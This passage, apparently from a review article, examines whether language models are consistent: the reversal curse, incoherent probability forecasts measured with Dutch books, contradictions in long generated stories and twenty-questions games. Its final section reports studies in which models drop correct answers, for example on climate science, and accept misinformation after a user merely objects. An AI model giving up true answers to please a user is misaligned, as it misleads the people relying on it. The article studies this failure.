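| Who is the son of A? | B | as in training | inverse |
| Who is the father of B? | A | reversed | same |
| B is the son of whom? | A | reversed | inverse |

The models did far better when the names came in the trained order, whichever relation the question used. In the best conditions, they answered more than 95% of questions like "Who is the son of A?" correctly, although the text had never called B a son, so they had learned how fathers and sons relate. They did much worse on "Who is the father of B?", even though it uses the same relation as the training sentence. The same gap appeared with symmetric relations such as friendship, where misunderstanding the inverse can't be the cause because the inverse is the same relation.

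But the gap almost vanished for jobs, which the training text stated in both orders ("A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A").

This is strong evidence that word order causes the failure in small models trained on simple template sentences. Zhu, Liu and colleagues did not test for this failure in models that had already learned from ordinary text, where rare or ambiguous relations could add other difficulties.

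### One stored fact or two?

If left-to-right prediction is the cause, models trained another way should have less trouble with reversal. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama. Masked diffusion models also learn by filling in blanks, predicting randomly hidden words from the words on both sides. When Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained one on their family data, it did about equally well in both orders.

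The reason may seem obvious, since hiding the first name in "A is B" teaches the model to recover A from B. But in that example B stands to the right of the gap, and in "B is ___" it stands to the left. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, set out to explain why learning carries over from one arrangement to the other. In a one-layer model, a word B at position j adds the following amount to the score of A at a hidden position i:

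α(i, j) × Y(A, B).

Y(A, B) is the strength of the stored link from B to A, and it doesn't depend on the words' positions. α(i, j) is the attention from the hidden position i to position j. Training on "___ is B" increases Y(A, B), and the question "B is ___" uses the same value if the model also attends to B in its new position.

Jeon and colleagues tested this by training one-layer models on pairs of letters in one order only. The masked diffusion model got 34% to 56% of the reversed questions right, depending on sequence length, and a left-to-right model got none. They then changed only how the model encodes each token's position. With sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% under a method that mixes position into the stored content, 43.1% under RoPE, which most current models use, and 99.8% under a method that only adjusts attention for distance. Their account predicts this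 ranking. The effect also appeared in LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model. Fine-tuning it on parents and children in one order steadily raised the probability of the right answer in the other order, though that probability stayed below the one for the trained order.

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked at whether a model that passes the reversal test has stored one fact or two. They trained BERT in its usual way, by hiding words for it to predict, and trained Gemma 3 4B on sentences with hidden words, each followed by the complete sentence. Both methods make a model predict words from the text on either side of them. Reverse accuracy on the invented celebrities rose to 86.4% for BERT and 45.0% for Gemma. When the training never hid A, so neither model had to predict it, reverse accuracy fell to 0%.

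They then compared each model's internal activity as it predicted B from A with its activity as it predicted A from B. If one representation served both directions, the two patterns should resemble each other more than they resemble the patterns for unrelated facts, but they were far apart. Given the change in activity from one fact to another, a simple classifier also couldn't reliably tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store each fact as two entries, although they note that their classifier could have missed a more complicated link. Some distance between the patterns is also expected because the model is about to produce a different name in each case.

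The two accounts are compatible. Y(A, B) and Y(B, A) are different numbers, like the two cells for Norway and Oslo in the toy table. Training with hidden words fills in both cells, because it hides A in some examples and B in others, while left-to-right training fills in only one. The sharing that Jeon and colleagues describe lets a model use the link from B to A wherever B appears in the sentence, but doesn't connect that link to the one from A to B. On this reading, a model that passes the test has two separate dispositions, which agree because the same sentence produced both.

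### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to train the model on both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping units such as names intact. "Oslo is the capital of Norway" would become "Norway of capital the is Oslo". They argue that more ordinary text can't solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of words. Their models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computing. They also did better on standard tasks than models trained on the same data, but they had a second pass over every text. Coda-Forno and colleagues warn that changing the data in this way may distort the statistics of the language. The method also doesn't teach a model to infer the reverse of a fact it has read in only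 one order.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a way to reduce the problem without adding reversed facts to the training data. Instead, they added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These sentences don't reveal who is married to whom, but a model with 1 billion parameters then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before.

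Their explanation is that training favors simple solutions. In the one-layer model they analyzed, it tends toward the weights with the smallest nuclear norm (a measure of a matrix's complexity) that still fit the data. Here is a stripped-down version for the fact that Alice's husband is Bob:

| Input | Output "Alice" | Output "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 (her name) | 1 (her husband) |
| Bob | ? | 1 (his name) |

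Putting 0 in the empty cell gives a nuclear norm of about 2.24, and putting 1 there gives 2, the lowest possible value (own calculation). The simplest table that fits the training data therefore also contains the link from Bob to Alice. Without the sentences about names, only the "husband" cell has to be filled, and the simplest table leaves the rest at 0.

The proof assumes that the model represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, which is an idealization. And even at best, the model failed half of the reversed questions. But the result narrows what Coda-Forno and colleagues found. The model may need practice producing the name "Alice", but it doesn't have to practice producing it in response to "Bob".

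Putting the fact in the prompt works much better than any of these changes to training. When Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three worked examples and then a statement in one order, it reversed the statement correctly 97% to 100% of the time. Even the smallest version, with 350 million parameters, could do it. Both names are already in the prompt, so the model only has to pick the right one. Coda-Forno and colleagues cite Lampinen and colleagues (2025) for the broader point that models generalize flexibly from information in their context, but often not from information in their weights.

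A model's success with a fact in the prompt is weak evidence of what it infers from its training text. In the experiment on invented families, models trained on 2,000 families could answer "Who is the son of A?" from memory more than 95% of the time, but they almost always failed when the prompt stated a fact about new people and asked for its inverse. With 200,000 families, accuracy from memory fell below 5%, while accuracy from the prompt rose steeply. Zhu, Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in recall to the number of names a model of fixed size had to memorize.

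Putting the fact in the prompt also helps only if someone can find it. A model could in principle find it by listing actors and recalling each one's mother until it reached Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but this would work only if its list included Tom Cruise.

### Is this inconsistency at all?

Failing to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is different from denying that he is Tom Cruise. The prompt in the celebrity test told GPT-4 to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, and that reply counts as a failure in the 33% figure, as does any wrong name. Even a wrong name may not contradict the model's first answer, because a mother can have several children. For the invented people, a wrong name usually would contradict it, because each description was meant to fit one person.

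A yes-or-no question such as "Is Tom Cruise Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" would be a better test for contradiction. The prompt contains both names, so a model that has stored the fact in either direction may be able to retrieve it. A model that names the mother correctly and then answers "no" contradicts itself. If it answers "yes", it can retrieve the fact in response to some questions but not others, as happens to people when a name is on the tip of their tongue. In the behavioral sense of "belief", such a model only partly believes the fact.

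Separate storage could still lead to real contradictions. Berglund and colleagues cite research by Meng and colleagues in which editing a fact inside a model changed it in only one direction. If a model had learned in both orders that Oslo is the capital of Norway, then after such an edit it could output both "The capital of Norway is Bergen" and "Oslo is the capital of Norway."

Some reversals are invalid, and a model is right not to make them. "Oslo is the capital of Norway" can be reversed because a country normally has one capital, but "Oslo is a city" can't because there are many other cities. Zhu, Huang and colleagues point out that training a model to treat both orders alike might teach it to turn "John is tall" into "tall is John". Berglund and colleagues propose testing whether models infer "not X implies not Y" from "X implies Y", although this inference, unlike the contrapositive,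 is invalid. Jeon and colleagues leave open when the transfer they describe would produce harmful reversals of this sort. A fair test of any remedy therefore has to include statements that should not be reversed.

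## Do the probabilities that models state obey the laws of probability?

Asking a model for a probability gives a finer test than asking for yes or no. If a model puts the chance of rain in Oslo tomorrow at 0.7, the laws of probability limit the numbers it can coherently give for related events:

| Rule | Requirement | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.7 for rain, 0.5 for no rain |
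| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most P(A) | 0.3 for wind, 0.4 for wind and rain |
| Addition | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B can't both happen | 0.4 for a high below 10°C, 0.3 for 10 to 15°C, 0.8 for below 15°C |
| Product | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.5 for rain, 0.6 for wind if it rains, 0.5 for both |

P(B given A) is the probability of B, assuming that A happens. The rules apply to probabilities that a model states based on the same information. How those probabilities should change after new evidence is a separate question.

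### Dutch books

In 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected these rules to betting. A forecaster's stated probability for any event can be treated as the price at which it will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster that assigns both the Republicans and the Democrats a 60% chance of winning a presidential election. It would buy a ticket on each party for 60 cents, paying $1.20 in total. At most one ticket can pay out, so it would lose at least 20 cents whoever won. A set of bets with a guaranteed loss like this is called a Dutch book.

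De Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. The proof that coherence rules out a Dutch book is short. If the probabilities are coherent, some probability distribution produces them all. Under that distribution, every ticket is worth its price on average, so any combination of bets has an average gain of zero and can't make money in every outcome.

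The imaginary bettor is only a way to measure how incoherent a set of numbers is, so nobody needs to place these bets, and it doesn't matter that a model might refuse them.

### Forecasts that nobody can grade yet

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) wanted a way to find errors in systems whose answers people can't grade. Nobody in 2023 could know whether a forecast for the 2026 World Cup was right. But if a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning, it should also have given Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gave a lower chance, at least one of the two forecasts was wrong.

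Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were very inconsistent forecasters. For example, the models sometimes predicted that a sporting record would be worse in a later year than in an earlier one, which is impossible. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, was also inconsistent. It rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). When the researchers rotated and mirrored 200,000 positions in ways that make no difference to the game, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

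Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked whether models' errors follow a pattern. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models 24 pairs of events about English weather and world politics, and asked separately for the probability of each event and of combinations such as "A and B". They then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero, for instance

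P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B).

Psychologists had already run this test on people. They found that sums with equal numbers of plus and minus signs average about zero, sums with one extra plus sign come out too high, and sums with two extra come out too high by about twice as much. The four models showed the same pattern.

According to the Bayesian Sampler, one theory of the human results, people imagine a few cases, count how often the event happens, and then pull the result toward 0.5. If someone imagines eight days, counts the rainy ones, and adds one rainy and one dry day for caution, their average answer is 0.8 times the underlying probability plus 0.1. Underlying probabilities of 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B but not A" and 0.5 for "A or B" become 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.60. The extra 0.1 in each judgment cancels only when an identity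 adds as many probabilities as it subtracts.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that predicting the next word involves a similar kind of inference. Their data can't establish this, because a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts each judgment, fits the models' answers about as well, and a model that answered 0.5 to everything would produce the same kind of deviations. The results do show that the answers lean toward the middle.

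### Are coherent forecasters more accurate?

Fluri and colleagues scored each rule in its own way, so the scores couldn't be added together. Paleka and colleagues scored every rule in the same unit, the profit a trader could guarantee. They treated the forecaster as a market maker that posts its probabilities as prices. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to q earns log q − log p if the claim is true, and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it is false.

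Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to 1, and earns about 0.01 whichever is true. For a claim with probability f and a negation with probability g, the largest guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g)).

The logarithm gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by the same amount as 0.5 and 0.6, but they yield a larger profit, about 0.057 (own calculation). This seems right, because a forecaster who states 0.89 and 0.01 gives a 1% chance to something that its other answer puts at 11%.

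Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the test of complements on 58% of questions from prediction markets and 52% of questions based on news articles.

They could also compare coherence with accuracy, because the questions had already resolved. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. In the table, a positive correlation means that forecasters who offered traders more profit tended to be less accurate.

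| Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Product rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Complements | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rules involving conditional probabilities were the best indicators of accuracy. The exact ranking of the rules may not hold in other studies, because the simplest rule gave contradictory results on the two datasets and the study covered few forecasters. Part of the correlation probably reflects general ability, since error rates on MMLU, a broad exam, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten rules.

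Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and replaced its original answer with the price the trader would set. This made the forecasts more coherent on the rules the program used, but didn't reliably improve their coherence on other rules or their accuracy.

### Betting against stock forecasts

Checking one rule at a time can miss incoherence that appears only when many answers are combined. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) therefore search for the best set of bets against all of a model's answers at once.

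The test covered 100 cases, two stocks for each of 50 trading dates from late 2025. Each prompt listed the stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and asked about the next day's return. Three cut-offs, at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, split the possible returns into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "below −1" or "not between 0 and 1". A model answered each question in a separate session, giving a probability to four decimal places.

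Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i and bᵢ the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. The bet gains bᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if the event happens and −bᵢpᵢ if it doesn't. The arbitrage profit is the largest total gain that the bets can guarantee when the absolute values of the stakes add up to at most 1. A linear program finds the stakes that achieve it.

In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one:

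| | Return between −1 and 0 | Return between 0 and 1 | Any other return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for the two narrow tickets | −0.2611 | −0.2611 | −0.2611 |
| Received for the wide ticket | +0.2722 | +0.2722 | +0.2722 |
| Winnings on the narrow tickets | +0.3333 | +0.3333 | 0 |
| Payout on the wide ticket | −0.3333 | −0.3333 | 0 |
| Profit | +0.0111 | +0.0111 | +0.0111 |

The profit also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the answers coherent, measured by the largest change to any one of them. Here, raising the first two numbers by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent.

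Andrews and Sarkar prove that the two quantities are always equal. The bettor wants stakes that win against every outcome, and so against every probability distribution over outcomes. By the minimax theorem, the guaranteed profit is the same if the distribution is fixed first and the bettor then responds to it. The best response is to put the whole stake on the event with the largest gap between the model's number and the distribution's, and the profit equals that gap. The guaranteed profit is therefore the smallest value this gap can take across all distributions. It is zero only if some distribution matches every number, which proves the other half of de Finetti's theorem.

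The 15 models ranged from small open ones to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent, with an average profit of 0.002 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199. So in a typical case, making Mistral's answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B. Rounding to four decimals can add at most 0.00005 to these profits.

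Profit therefore varied about a hundredfold, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. That narrow range reflects the difficulty of predicting stocks more than any similarity between the models. If returns followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero, a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities would still score about 0.205 on these 14 events (own calculation), so good forecasts had little room to score better than others. Coherence distinguished the models much better. Profits differed significantly for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 pairs for Brier scores. Ranking the models by profit still gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

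Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions, using only GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about events that link two stocks or two days raised incoherence, even when the number of events stayed the same. Telling the model how many of the 60 returns fell in each range lowered incoherence. Telling it to count them itself raised incoherence, perhaps because it miscounted differently in different sessions. Averaging five answers to each question helped little, since the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases.

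Irrelevant remarks raised incoherence up to about tenfold. The largest increases came when a user mentioned a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%" or said they felt optimistic. Even mentioning that the user had drunk coffee or had a phone battery at 70% raised incoherence significantly. Optimism could be a reason to expect a rise, but a coherent model would then lower its probability of a fall by the same amount. If an anchor instead pulls both probabilities toward the same number, they may no longer add up to 1. For example, moving 0.6 for a rise and 0.4 for a fall halfway to 0.7 would give 0.65 and 0.55, which add up to 1.2.

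### Do "true" and "false" add up to one?

Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested whether the probabilities that language models state for a claim and its negation add up to 1. They ran simulations of public opinion in which each simulated person is a language model that reports how likely a claim is after seeing other people's reports. The models were small open versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, each with 3 or 4 billion parameters. Across 2,304 situations from a running simulation, Qwen's two probabilities added up to 1.18 on average.

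Ordinary claims and their negations may not be exact opposites, so Imel and Qi also built 24 small worlds with two possible outcomes each, such as a box holding one token that is either red or blue. They compared two changes to a prompt. One replaced "the token is red" with "the token is blue" and every probability p in the prompt with 1 − p, while the other only rephrased the sentence. Switching to the opposite outcome caused an inconsistency two to ten times larger than rephrasing did. The word "not" can't be the cause, because neither sentence contains it.

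The comparison isn't quite even, because the first change alters every number in the prompt and the second alters none. In the forecasting test, where the prompts contained no such numbers, o1-mini broke the rules for complements and paraphrases about equally often.

The errors were also concentrated in a minority of cases. When the prompt included a record of the actual outcome, Qwen's answers added up to exactly 1 in 215 of 288 pairs. Its average error over all the pairs was 0.17, so the other 73 must have missed by about 0.67 on average (own calculation). To miss by that much, the model must have rated both outcomes as likely or both as unlikely, even though the prompt contained the right answer.

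How researchers obtain a probability can even reverse the direction of the error. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked two models about 160 texts that each fit one of three labels. For each text, they asked about every label ("Is it true that the label is neutral?") and its negation. One model, Jev, returns probabilities instead of text. From the other, Qwen3.8-27B, they took both the token probability of "yes" and a stated probability.

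| | Jev | Qwen, stated | Qwen, token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sum for a label and its negation | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Average distance of that sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.293 |
| Average sum for all three labels | 1.14 | 1.03 (own calculation) | 0.71 |

Qwen rejected both a label and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs when measured by token probability. When measured by stated probability, it rejected both in only 10 pairs and accepted both in 47. A finding that a model "gives too much probability to yes" may therefore be true for only one way of asking.

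### The newest models

Current models do much better on some of these tests. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the rule for complements almost perfectly. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven recent models a harder task based on the law of total probability. Suppose a model judges from a news source's record that there is a 0.7 probability that the source is careful. It also judges that the source's latest report has a 0.9 probability of being true if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. The overall probability that the report is true should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Potash asked for these probabilities in separate sessions and compared each model's direct answer for the overall probability with the value calculated from its other answers.

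On average, the two differed by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. All seven models were nearly coherent when the prompt stated every probability in a simple synthetic problem. The gaps were largest for claims that had several linked parts and whose sources were described only with words like "usually". For these claims, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was 0.80 in log-odds, or about 19 percentage points for a probability near 50% (own calculation).

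Potash also repeated some questions in three wordings, to separate answers that fluctuate from answers that conflict every time. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but many of Gemini's gaps persisted across wordings, while GLM's mostly varied around zero, so averaging several answers would shrink them. In every model, larger gaps went with less accurate answers (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly automatic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth, but a user can still use large gaps to spot doubtful answers without knowing the right ones.

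### Objections to the test

A forecaster can be coherent and still be useless. Andrews and Sarkar imagine one that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and no bettor could make a Dutch book against it (a set of bets that guarantees it a loss). A model that gave each of three labels a probability of 1/3 every time would also be coherent.

Correcting incoherent probabilities still improves their average score, whether the claim is true or false. If a model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, changing these to 0.45 and 0.55 lowers the average Brier score from 0.305 to 0.3025 if the claim is true, and from 0.205 to 0.2025 if it is false. Imel and Qi show that, in general, if the two numbers sum to 1 + δ, subtracting δ/2 from each lowers the average score by δ²/4. But this is an average over both wordings, and the score for one of them can get worse. When Imel and Qi fed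 the corrected numbers back into their simulation, the final result beat the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models.

People also state incoherent probabilities, but not all models err in the way people do. People's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to about 1, but their probabilities for three or more exclusive possibilities usually add up to more. Jev's answers resemble this, with an error of 0.14 for three labels and 0.06 for two. Qwen's token probabilities do not, since they add up to less than 1 in both cases. Current models also differ from each other in their biases. On claims with several parts, Potash found that Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the whole claim too much probability relative to its parts, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave it too little. People may also be the wrong benchmark when a program combines a model's probabilities automatically, because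 nobody is there to notice that they don't fit together.

The objection most relevant to belief is that separate sessions share no memory. Imel and Qi accept that the laws of probability alone don't require separate sessions to agree. When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 stock questions in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared, which suggests that it had worked out a new answer in each session instead of drawing on one fixed distribution. But Jev was no more coherent when it received ten related questions together.

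But a forecaster can be coherent without remembering its earlier answers. Each model had the same weights and received the same 60 returns in every session, so a model that always derived the same distribution from them would have given matching answers. Andrews and Sarkar tested the models in separate sessions because users also ask their questions that way.

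## Do models contradict themselves in long texts and conversations?

Models contradict themselves even within a single text or conversation, where the context contains everything they have already written. This is harder to excuse than conflicting answers in separate sessions, which share no memory. A model's story may give one character two names, or a chatbot may say yes in its third reply and no to an equivalent question in its seventh. A chatbot may also drop a right answer because the user objects. Since it usually does this openly, the change should be judged by whether the chatbot had a good reason for it.

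### Contradictions within a text

In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) developed an early way to detect when models invent facts. They had a model write two sentences from the same context and tested whether the sentences conflicted. For example, a model writing about an obscure engineer might give her year of birth as 1912 in one sentence and 1921 in the other. But the finished biography would include only one of these dates, so the method detects unreliable knowledge more than contradictions in the text itself.

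In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in finished stories. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They divide errors into five categories: timeline and plot, characterization, the rules of the story's world, factual details, and narrative style. In one story, a patient is called Michael Johnson in a hospital file but Robert Wilson on his identity card. In another, a lady in Victorian London takes out an iPhone.

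A language model, o4-mini, does the checking. It picks out passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs and quotes both sides of every contradiction it reports. The main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words, averaged over a model's stories:

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
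| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.670 | 2,765 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. Errors were most common in factual details and timelines. Two systems that plan and write a story in several steps scored 0.674 and 1.033, so they were no more consistent than the best single models.

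The true rates are probably higher than those in the table. To test the checker, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were real. If it does as well on models' own errors, the true rates are about 1.6 times those in the table (own calculation). Even then, GPT-5 would contradict itself in only about one story in seven. Two professional novelists who read the same 200 stories found just 171 of the planted errors, so most readers would probably miss many of these contradictions. But the checker can't distinguish mistakes from deliberate plot twists. Also, all the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

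For six of the seven error types whose positions Li and colleagues report, the original fact appeared 20% to 24% of the way through the story, on average, and the contradiction at 34% to 49%. Two passages at random points would average 33% and 67% (own calculation), so the contradictions come earlier than chance would predict, unless the checker overlooks more of the late ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea that models lose track of a story's beginning as they approach its end. The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to the story's length, more slowly than the number of sentence pairs that could conflict, which quadruples when the length doubles.

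Uncertainty may explain contradictions better than forgetting does. Li and colleagues measured the entropy of two Qwen3 models' next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. In passages with errors, entropy was 12% higher than in the whole text for the larger model and 19% higher for the smaller one. They suggest that a writing program could stop and check the story whenever entropy rises. But many of the errors involve names and numbers, which are hard to predict even in a story without mistakes, so a fairer comparison would be with correct names and numbers.

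### A secret choice in twenty questions

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested what happens when a fact, unlike those in a story, is not in the text. They gave a model a list of ten numbers or ten objects, told it to choose one in secret, and had a second model ask yes-or-no questions to find out which.

After each answer, they copied the conversation so far into a separate branch and asked the model there for the index of its target, a digit from 0 to 9. The main game continued without this question, so it could not influence later answers. The method distinguishes two kinds of failure, contradiction and drift. If a model answers that its object has white parts and later that it doesn't, it has contradicted itself, and another model acting as judge can detect this from the conversation alone. If the model gives the polar bear's index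 in one branch and the panda's in the next, its choice has drifted, but a player would not notice this if every answer so far is true of both animals.

The table gives the share of turns at which the hidden choice changed and the share of games with contradictory answers:

| Model | Numbers: choice changed | Numbers: contradictory games | Objects: choice changed | Objects: contradictory games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
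| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 0% | 22.6% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.4% | 42.9% | 11.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.5% | 81.0% | 37.7% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 54.3% | 28.6% | 27.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12.3% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o changed its choice in every game but never contradicted itself. This is possible because a player's answers are consistent as long as at least one candidate fits all of them, even if the player hasn't settled on one. Random sampling can't explain why the models without reasoning changed their choices, because Luo and colleagues ran those models at temperature zero. The choice became stable when the prompt stated it.

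A training experiment suggests that changing the chosen number and contradicting itself are largely separate failures in a model. Before training, Qwen2.5 14B changed its chosen number at 36.8% of turns, and every game contained a contradiction. When Luo and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from the probabilities it had given in the first branch, the choice changed at only 14.0% of turns, but every game still contained a contradiction. When they instead trained it on the branch answers from games without contradictions, the share of games with a contradiction fell to 14.3%, but the choice still changed at 31.6% of turns.

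Luo and colleagues conclude that models lack stable internal beliefs. A more cautious reading is that the models never chose a secret and instead picked a suitable candidate whenever a branch required one. The models tested are also older, and a secret that a model must invent is a special case. A model that is inconsistent about its secret number may still be consistent about the capital of Norway, which it can draw from its weights at every turn.

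### Changing an answer under pushback

In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues tested how models respond to pushback, meaning a user's disagreement without new evidence. After a model answered a question, they challenged the answer with a reply such as "Are you sure?" The model's accuracy was lower after the challenge than before it.

UNESCO and University College London published a larger test in November 2026 in the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*. According to *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN news story carried by Global Issues, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models. They started with simple disagreement, then claimed expertise, and finally presented fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some of its correct answers, and some even denied that carbon dioxide is the main driver of climate change.

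About eight in ten of the answers that changed, not of all answers, did so at the first objection. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* puts the total fall in accuracy at 31 to 35 percentage points, so the first objection would account for about 25 to 28 of those points (own calculation). Models usually get about 90% of straightforward climate questions right, so the total fall would leave most of their right answers unchanged even after the fabricated evidence.

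The result also can't show that a mild objection is more persuasive than false evidence, because mild disagreement always came first. It had the first chance to change the least stable answers, and fabricated evidence could change only the answers that remained. A fair comparison would require trying each of them first in separate conversations. The result does show that a mild objection is often enough to change an answer. The objection was "I don't think that's right", according to *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The article adds that the models lost accuracy only once users began to argue, and not when users merely introduced themselves as climate scientists, policy advisers or skeptics.

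Some models resist pressure to accept falsehoods better than others. KhudaBukhsh, of the Rochester Institute of Technology, pressed chatbots to accept false claims about films and novels. According to his account, republished by Stuff (2026), Claude resisted most, followed fairly closely by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind. He notes that films and novels are self-contained, so the results may not carry over to subjects where experts disagree or the facts are uncertain.

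A University of Arizona study examined longer conversations with seven older models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1. The university's press release, *Study*, reports that all seven were more likely to accept misinformation about obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement. A model that is about equally unsure either way might well do this. Simple deference doesn't explain it, since a model that only deferred to the user would accept the statement once and keep accepting it.

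Two of the study's other results are easy to misread. DeepSeek appeared to be the easiest model to persuade, but mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably. Four of the models corrected 100% of their errors when asked to reconsider, but on true-or-false questions, a model that reversed every such answer would do equally well. Only a test that challenges both right and wrong answers can distinguish a model that rechecks its answers from one that changes them whenever it is challenged.

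### Why earlier answers don't bind a model

People usually remember the claims they have made, whereas a language model has only its context, which includes its earlier statements but no separate list of its commitments. To stay consistent, the model has to find the relevant sentence among thousands and give it enough weight. When a model answers in a game of twenty questions, no earlier sentence names the object it is supposed to have chosen.

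Attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next, becomes less reliable in long contexts. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models struggled with texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. But the errors in stories of under 10,000 words appear early, which suggests that unreliable attention isn't the whole explanation for those contradictions.

A model may also contradict itself after a user objects, because its next reply has to follow from both its earlier answer and the objection. If the model concedes, the concession becomes part of the context too, which may make it harder for the model to return to its original answer. A model's stated beliefs can also shift when no one objects. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) studies how they shift as a conversation or reading material fills the model's context.

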